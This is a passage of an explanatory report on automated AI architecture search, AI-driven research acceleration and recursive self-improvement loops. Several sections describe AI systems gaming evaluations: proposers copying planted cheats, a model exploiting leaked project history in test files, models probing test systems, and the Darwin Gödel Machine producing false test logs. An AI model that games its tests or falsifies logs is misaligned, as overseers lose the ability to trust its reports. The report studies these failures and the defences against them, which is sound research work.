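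Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, because in a study Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The setting also made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest program could pass. In an architecture search, honest designs can score well, and there is often no explicit rule for a proposer to break. However, an archive exists to be copied from, and a proposer can pass on a parent's leak without noticing, through ordinary selection. Vaid's results concern the additional risk that a model will recognise an exploit in the archive and treat its high score as approval.

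This suggests that marking a faulty design as rejected in an archive may not be enough. A careful team would remove the design and recheck its descendants and any stored explanation of why it did well. The drawback is that later proposers can no longer learn from the mistake. Vaid has not yet tested whether removal stops the fault from spreading, but recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

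### What each defence costs

The scorer can run on a separate system and return only a number. This makes targeted exploits harder, but it requires extra engineering and gives the proposer less information. The proposer still needs some feedback, since Genesys produced far less valid code without the checker's reports. A reasonable compromise is to show the proposer the results of validity checks but hide the code and data that determine fitness.

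AIDE² separates the two kinds of score. While the agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. The system then grades the agent by

*g* = (1/*T*) × (*r*₁ + … + *r*_T)

where *T* is the number of tasks and *r*ₜ is the score of its chosen solution to task *t* on private data. Each task also has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both the language model and the running of its solutions, so an agent cannot win by spending more. But the system uses *g* to choose among 100 versions of the agent, and selection can find faults in a hidden score too.

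One safeguard is to freeze the code before final scoring. In *AI4AI-Bench*, only the source code reaches the final evaluation, which trains the model again from scratch. The agent can't submit prepared weights or stored results, or respond to the final score. Such a run takes up to 12 hours, too long for every candidate in a large search. Teams can use it for finalists, but by then faults in the faster scores may have shaped the entire search.

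**Fresh benchmarks.** New questions expose designs that suit only the old ones, as well as faults in a particular test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at the company Poolside jumped by 20% on one software benchmark over a weekend. The team suspected an exploit because the model's results on other benchmarks did not improve. They found that the model was exploiting the projects' history, which was still in the test files. Good benchmarks take time to build, and each becomes less informative once people use it to choose designs.

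Another team can retrain the design independently, using its own programs and data and giving the baseline the same computing time. This exposes faults in the original scoring and most advantages from unequal compute, but it requires another full training run for both models. It may not expose a leak that lets the candidate see later tokens, because the leak is in the candidate's own code. Having the model generate text can help reveal such a leak, because the later tokens don't exist yet and the model loses its advantage. A very low loss combined with poor writing is a strong warning sign.

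**Instructions and attack tests.** Telling a model not to cheat takes almost no effort. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test system. Zhong and colleagues instead use one model to repeatedly attack an evaluator and then repair it. This requires many more calls to a language model and can only fix the faults that the attacker finds.

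### When a result looks too good to be true

An anomaly limit rejects any result better than a set threshold. It takes almost no computing time and catches both accidental faults and targeted exploits if their effect on the score is large. It misses small leaks, and a proposer with access to the threshold can keep its results just below it.

The rule also can't distinguish an exploit from a breakthrough. At 20 million parameters, ASI-ARCH's 10% limit on improvement in loss corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 97 for DeltaNet to about 61. Few legitimate changes to a well-developed design would improve it that much, so the rule is sensible when only small gains are expected. But large gains do occur, especially when the starting design is weak. In Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, the first change that the agent kept raised accuracy from about 70% to 91% by adding a missing standard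 component. A 10% limit on improvement would have rejected this change, which was the most useful of the run.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 candidates, 50 exceed the limit because of a leak and one because it is a real breakthrough. Any candidate over the limit then has a 98% chance of being faulty, but rejecting them all would discard the one design that would have justified the search. If a causality test first catches 49 of the 50 leaks, two candidates remain above the limit, and one of them is the breakthrough.

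Setting such designs aside therefore makes more sense than discarding them. The search can stop them from becoming parents while someone tests for leaks, retrains them and reads the code. At the rate in this example, about nine of ASI-ARCH's 1,773 candidates would need this review, few enough for a person to examine each one.

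## How much does automated architecture design speed up AI research today?

There seems to be no published evidence that automated architecture design has made the best AI models improve faster. AI tools in general save researchers a lot of time on writing code and running experiments. But training still takes time, and the architectures found by automated search offer small gains at best. The leading laboratories give different accounts of how much AI has sped up their research overall.

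### From more experiments to better models

A claim that AI speeds up research can mean any of three things, each of which can happen without the next: each researcher runs more experiments, algorithms improve faster (so training to a given quality takes less compute), or the best models improve faster.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, seven for proposing designs and writing code and three for waiting while models train. If AI cut the seven weeks to nothing, the project would take three weeks and so go about 3.3 times as fast. After that, better coding could not shorten it any further. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

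1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. With *f* = 0.7, making the work ten times as fast speeds up the project 2.7 times, and making it 100 times as fast raises this only to 3.26 times.

Even the 3.3-fold speedup depends on spare GPUs. The team now trains as many models in three weeks as it used to train in ten, so it uses 3.3 times as much compute per week. A laboratory that already keeps all its GPUs busy can't run more experiments of the same size, however quickly it gets the code. To speed up its research, it has to choose experiments better or make them smaller, as Genesys and ASI-ARCH do.

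More experiments also don't guarantee much better algorithms. ASI-ARCH's long search improved only slightly on DeltaNet, and its finalists trained more slowly. To match DeltaNet's total training time, they would have to reach the same quality with 18% to 32% fewer tokens.

Finally, the best models improve partly because developers spend more on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms became about 2.1 times as efficient per year between 2012 and 2023. It also cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1 times per year. Multiplied together, these give about 8.6 times per year. If algorithms improved 3.3 times as fast, their yearly factor would be 2.1 to the power of 3.3, or about 12, and the total would be about 49. A year's growth would then take between six and seven months, making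 progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large effect, but much smaller than 3.3, and it assumes that algorithmic progress keeps pace with the number of experiments. In practice, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

### Can agents improve the algorithms that train models?

*AI4AI-Bench*, an August 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents can use experiments to develop better training algorithms. It does not cover architectures, so it is only indirect evidence about systems like Genesys.

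The benchmark has ten tasks, each built on a real research codebase. The agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the training algorithm, and can test its ideas any number of times with a quick approximate measurement. The benchmark's developers then run both the agent's code and the original from scratch under the same conditions, and score the results with an evaluation that the agent cannot access.

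They tested six models, most at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The table gives the best result on each task.

| Task | Measure | Original algorithm | Best of 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Coding problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in Sokoban, a puzzle game | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% |
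| Distillation (a small model learns from a larger one) | Competition maths problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Reward modelling | Human preferences predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Preference optimisation | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 |
| Unlearning (removing specific knowledge) | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 |
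| Generating molecules | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Averaging 72 image classifiers | Accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Pruning (removing 70% of a model's weights) | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |

To combine these measures, the developers put every result on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no useful information scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the score is

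0.1 + 0.9 × (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

For example, raising the share of instructions followed from 42.4% to 62.2% closes 34% of the distance to 100%, which gives a score of 0.41. (For perplexity, the calculation uses logarithms.)

The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191, Kimi K3 0.174, Claude Sonnet 5 0.145, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.135 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.117. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse. About two thirds of these were near misses, with scores of at least 0.09, and some may be due to chance, since each configuration attempted each task only once. Nineteen attempts produced no usable model.

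The mean overstates how well the agents typically did, because a few big successes can outweigh many failures. A complete failure scores only 0.1 below the original algorithm, while a perfect result scores 0.9 above it. Most of the big successes came from Sokoban and pruning, where the averages were about 0.34 and 0.33. The average on the other eight tasks was about 0.12.

In both cases, the agents succeeded by changing the task. The original Sokoban algorithm learns by trial and error. The agents that solved every puzzle generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. This is sensible for Sokoban, where a program can work out the best move, but it doesn't help with problems that nobody knows how to solve. The original pruning method removes weights in a single pass with no training. One agent lowered the perplexity to about 13 by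 using a better rule for choosing the weights and then retraining the model, so part of its gain came from the retraining.

Another neural network computes the aesthetic score, so a score three times as high may come from images that exploit flaws in that network rather than from more attractive images.

Most agents never tried to change how the model learns. The developers, who left out Kimi K3, could classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only settings such as the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the training data or the kind of feedback the model learned from. These submissions scored an average of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without Sokoban, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes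 raised the scores.

Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest had a large effect on what the agents attempted. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents also tested more, with the typical number of measurements in the four hours rising from 4 to 16 for the GPT-5.6 models.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no human comparison. A perfect score is impossible on some tasks. For instance, a perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every token correctly with complete certainty. Human experts with four hours might not score much above 0.25 either. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since August, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores probably already understate what the best current agents can do.

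### Anthropic's figures

The laboratories themselves report much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also gives several measures of how this has affected research, with caveats for each.

| Measure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Counts quantity, and "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity |
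| Researchers' own estimates of their output | 4 times as much as without AI (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | The true figure is probably somewhat lower |
| Speeding up a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original code is, and does not carry over to real training |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher took | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Only covers cases where the researcher had taken a detour |

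The speed-up test is the most similar to architecture search. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times code that trains a small model, trying to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Comparing models on this test is informative because the task stayed the same, but Claude did not choose the task or how to measure success.

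The evidence that models can choose what to do next is weaker. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

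In one project that covered the full research process, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

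These figures mostly measure output per person. Writing eight times as much code does not necessarily make the whole job eight times as fast. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic itself cites this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Anthropic measures progress in the models themselves by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The acceleration is evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't identify the cause, because developers also spent more on compute over the same period. The measurements are also becoming less reliable. METR, the research group behind them, warned in November that models' abilities in AI research were rising fast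 and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the company's research while people remain involved.

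In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing architectures among the tasks that AI now helps with, along with tuning settings, generating training data and finding bugs.

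Both accounts could be accurate. AI may do much of the work behind a new model without speeding up overall progress, for example if each improvement takes more work to find than the last. A company also has some reason to be cautious about reporting acceleration in a safety report, because evidence of it could call for stricter precautions. It has some reason to emphasise AI's contribution in an interview about its products.

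The faster release schedule doesn't establish how much automated architecture design speeds up AI research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the best model didn't necessarily improve four times.

The clearest figure for a saving in the training of a commercial model is still AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, reported in 2025. Algorithms become 2.1 times as efficient each year, or 1% more efficient about every five days, so this discovery equals roughly five days of normal progress. A search could accumulate many such gains, and Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops* notes that Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve its data centres. A new architecture that cut training compute by 10% would equal about seven weeks of progress, but neither Genesys nor ASI-ARCH has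 demonstrated a saving of that size.

Public discoveries give an independent check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, looks for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but it found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, the most relevant category here. The note covers only public discoveries, and laboratories may well be keeping others to themselves.

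### How much of past progress came from architecture?

The potential value of automated architecture design depends partly on how much architecture matters compared with data, training methods and compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure this for language models up to 2023. They expressed each improvement as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. An earlier estimate, from 2024, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

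They first trained small transformers with individual improvements removed, such as newer ways to normalise the numbers or encode the order of tokens. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times. If a search finds ten useful changes one at a time, their combined gain is therefore likely to be smaller than their separate results suggest.

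The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of performance, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a higher level, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives these estimates:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
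| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes measured | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

(The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.)

By this estimate, architecture accounts for most of the measured progress, but nearly all of its contribution came from one change that people made in 2017. Current search systems mostly produce changes like those in the third row. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures rather than refinements.

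Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its report that breakthroughs like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Both descriptions may be right, since a breakthrough can produce most of the gain while small fixes take up most of the work. Many of those fixes make large training runs stable. They barely change measured compute efficiency, but without them nobody could have trained transformers at the scale where their advantage is greatest. AI agents are already good at this kind of incremental work.

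The 72% is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend would change it a lot. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total of 3,360, and better data or many small improvements could explain the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the earlier estimate was about ten times too high, which would leave no shortfall to explain. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before they answer.

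This result also suggests that the earlier estimate, that progress could become 1.8 times as fast, is probably too high. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, measured efficiency rises every year because developers train larger models, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Such a model is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% per year as budgets rise. Some of the yearly factor of 2.1 is growth of this kind, which more experiments would not speed up.

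The scale of testing also affects whether a search can find the next big change. Genesys and ASI-ARCH first test their designs at 14 and 20 million parameters, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at that size, so a similar search would probably have detected its advantage but underestimated its advantage at larger scales by a factor of ten or more. Both systems would still tend to miss a design whose advantage appears only in larger models.

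## Could these loops lead to recursive self-improvement?

These loops could possibly lead to recursive self-improvement, but no published system has yet shown it in the full sense. An AI system would have to improve the process that produces its successors, and the successors would have to be better at this than it was. Architecture searches like Genesys meet neither condition, because the networks they discover are far too small to design anything. A few recent loops come closer. Whether any of them could keep speeding up depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out and how much the remaining steps, such as large training runs, slow the whole loop. Researchers have only rough estimates of both.

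The term "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, apply it to any system that changes itself, keeps the changes and uses the new version for its tasks and for further changes. Many agents already do this. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which nobody has built. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether progress could keep accelerating if human labour and computing power stopped growing.

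### Better designs from the same designer

In Genesys and ASI-ARCH, the archive grows but the language models that write the designs stay the same. A better archive only gives these models better material to start from, and progress in both systems slowed towards the end of the run.

To close the loop, someone would have to build a discovered block into a model large enough to write code, train that model and use it as the next proposer. Even then, one turn of the loop might have little effect on the next. If a new block cut the compute needed for both the proposer and the test training by 10%, ASI-ARCH could use the same total compute to test about 1,970 candidates instead of 1,773. At the same success rate, it would produce about 117 leading designs instead of 105. ASI-ARCH's finalists train more slowly than DeltaNet, so they would not save even that much compute.

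### A designer trained on its own best work

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, also changed the model that proposes designs. They asked a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters for small image classifiers, discarded the ones that didn't run and trained the rest for one pass over CIFAR-10. They added a design to the training collection if it reached 40% accuracy and wasn't a near copy of an earlier one. They then trained the language model on the enlarged collection and started the next cycle. The collection began with 1,698 training examples from existing networks, and the model added 455 designs over 22 cycles.

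| Cycle | Designs with valid code | Average accuracy after one pass | Trained designs with at least 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 28.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 29.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| 15 | 66.8% | 47.4% | 80.7% |
| 18 | 59.1% | 51.0% | 96.8% |
| 22 | 41.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy rose from well below to slightly above the 35% to 45% that simple standard networks typically reach under the same conditions. The share of valid code peaked at 74.5% in cycle 14 but ended lower than it began. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the model became too specialised, and that it may have overfitted to its own designs after cycle 18, when accuracy stopped rising.

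This is recursion on a small scale, since each version of the model wrote some of the training data for the next, but improvement stalled within 22 cycles. Accuracy after one pass through the training data mostly measures how fast a network starts to learn, and Khalid and colleagues don't claim the designs would beat hand-made ones after full training. People set the training method and the 40% threshold, so the model got better at writing classifiers without changing how it learned to write them.

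### An agent that rewrites its own code

AIDE², the system that reduced reward hacking in GPU programs, rewrites the code around a research agent's language model without changing the model itself. This code determines what the agent tries next and what goes into each prompt. An outer agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, proposes a change to the best version so far. The new version, running the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, then works through a set of AI research tasks and replaces the old one if it scores higher on hidden tests.

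In eight days, the main run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring candidate and included its entire history in every prompt. The final version switches among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different one on the best candidate. It also summarises its history, which made typical prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. The system's own rewrites therefore replaced the rule of always continuing from the current best design, a rule whose weakness Yu and colleagues analysed in architecture search.

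Seven accepted rewrites would be weak evidence on their own. Among 100 equally good versions whose grades differed only by chance, about four after the first would set a new record. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The timing in the main run is more convincing, because lucky records become rarer as a run goes on. Chance would produce about 1.3 records from step 28 onwards, but the run had five.

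The best evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used for selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. An earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of them, so progress wasn't steady across all kinds of tasks.

For the gains to compound, the improved agent must also be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by using the version from step 47 to do the rewriting and comparing it with Weco's agent in the same role, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference, and more runs would have been too expensive. AIDE² has therefore improved itself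 repeatedly, but it has not yet been shown to get better at improving itself.

Other self-improving agents have trouble carrying their gains over to new work. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on six games. After practice, agents did better on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty in 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game, and on harder instances in 14. On a different game that required the same kind of skill, they improved in only nine. An agent that improves itself on benchmark tasks may therefore not be much better at the harder research needed to build its successor.

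### A network that changes while it trains

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI agent works inside a network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal values, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and writes a short program to fix the problem. This program becomes a new layer, and ordinary training then continues and adjusts how much the network relies on it. The agent can also change the data, the objective and the update rule.

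One test used CLRS-Text, a set of classical algorithms written as text. A transformer trained in the usual way solved problems of the sizes it had seen but often failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The new layers raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. This task suits the method unusually well, because an algorithm is a rule that a program can apply at any size. doubleAI acknowledges that the countless statistical patterns in large datasets can't be written as code this way.

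In another test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and changed its own architecture. With a layer that reads the model's own internal values, its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. Neither Genesys nor ASI-ARCH attempts to have a capable language model redesign itself. But contests like these have only a few dozen problems each, so the gain amounts to a handful more solved. The test also measured only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the changed model would be any better at the next redesign.

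In the largest possible loop, a whole frontier model does much of the work of building the next one. Leading laboratories already do this in part, as the figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind show, but people still choose the direction and judge the results.

### A proof before the change or a test after it

The best-known theoretical design for a self-improving system, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, has a much stricter rule. Schmidhuber (2026) dates it to 2003 in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the change will give it a higher expected score than leaving the code as it is. As Srikanth and colleagues point out, such proofs are generally impractical, so working systems run a test instead.

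Testing makes self-improvement possible in practice, since nobody can prove in advance that a new block will lower a network's loss. A test can also approve a useful change that no one understands, which describes much of deep learning. (Schmidhuber's own methods from the 1990s also judged changes by measured reward.)

A system can accept a harmful change by mistake and then build on it. If each accepted change has a 10% chance of being harmful, a chain of seven has a 52% chance of containing at least one harmful change. In AIDE², a version that scores well by luck becomes the starting point for later versions. A system can also manipulate its tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it produced false test logs.

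Requiring a proof would prevent a system from accepting changes that only scored well by luck, but it would not fix a badly chosen goal. If a Gödel machine's goal were to maximize a benchmark score, the machine could prove that exploiting a flaw in the benchmark was worthwhile. A practical compromise would be to require proofs for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as causality, and tests for everything else.

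### When a loop speeds up

Economists use a standard model to assess whether such a loop would accelerate. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that *A* is proportional to *R*ʳ, so efficiency doubles *r* times each time *R* doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can do twice as much research per month. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in the time each doubling takes:

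2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because this factor is then below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1. Small differences add up quickly, as the last column shows.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 years |
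| 1.0 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 6.5 weeks |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 19 days |

With *r* at 1.5, the doubling times add up to less than five years, so the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within that time. The formula would have to stop applying at some point, but efficiency could rise a long way before that.

AI now does only part of the research. Suppose that doubling efficiency multiplies total research effort by 2ˢ, where *s* is 1 under full automation and lower today. The factor becomes 2^(1/*r* − *s*), and progress accelerates only if *r* × *s* is more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues use an equivalent condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration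 to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of the required effect, though they think the effect is growing.

### How large is *r*?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues use central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

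The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who are more cautious. They point out that the range of uncertainty includes values above and below 1, and that their measures of research input and its results are very imperfect. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is that detailed records of software progress over time are rare, so researchers have to turn to fields such as computer chess.

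The value of *r* depends heavily on the choice of data. If research input and efficiency have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that research staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3, so this calculation assumes that total input triples every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which Cunningham and colleagues report as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for frontier-scale models, *r* is about 0.8. If the factor is 3, *r* is 1. If it is 10, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, *r* is about 2.1. These estimates cover different periods and different parts of AI development, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress would accelerate.

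Some inputs to the wider forecasts are guesses. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. The reader worried that people would take the formal presentation as evidence that the numbers were reliable. The same caution applies to the 9% and 15% above, which Cunningham and colleagues call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

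### Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

The simple model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers can do twice as much research. But they need computing power to run experiments, and the stock of chips is fixed. The gain from adding researchers therefore depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for example by choosing better experiments or making them smaller.

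Suppose that the number of researchers grows 100-fold while the compute for experiments stays the same. If researchers and compute are poor substitutes, research output might be the harmonic mean of the two amounts, 2/(1/100 + 1/1), or 1.98. Output almost doubles, and even a million times as many researchers would not quite double it. If they are good substitutes, output might be ((√100 + √1)/2)², or about 30. These formulas correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2. The scarce input sets a ceiling on output only when the elasticity is below 1.

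Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their baseline estimate falls in the range that would allow recursive self-improvement. But Chan and colleagues explain that the available data give the opposite result if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on whether results from small models are a good enough guide to large ones, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to settle that.

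Making AI researchers cheaper to run doesn't enable them to do new kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model that separates efficiency gains from capability gains. Efficiency gains provide more AI labour from the same chips, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, the tasks depend on one another, so even a large surplus of AI labour on some of them doesn't make up for a shortage of people on the rest. An architecture block that halves the cost of running an AI model without making it more capable would improve only efficiency.

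### How long one turn of the loop takes

Real loops also move in steps, because each generation of AI has to be finished before it can help build the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, examines the effect of this. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't approach infinity on a particular date the way the simple model predicts for *r* above 1.

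Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year because they now run twice as fast, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

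Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Three-month runs would allow at most four generations of models a year, even with no time between them. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its first long training run. Smaller loops are much faster. AIDE² tested a new version of its agent about every two hours, but it rewrote only the code around a fixed model. Faster loops tend to change parts of a system that have limited room for improvement.

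Even a limited acceleration could matter a great deal. If progress were ten times as fast for one year and then slowed, society would have to absorb ten years of change in that year.

### Who expects what

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, either because more compute and data might not produce the judgement that sets great researchers apart from competent ones, or because chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction and judge the results, so efficiency gains compound but human decisions still limit the pace. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading towards this future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and further efficiency gains.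 Anthropic is least sure how alignment would turn out in this case, because small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that a rapid acceleration is consistent with the evidence but has not begun. They cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By some tentative extrapolations, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take people months.

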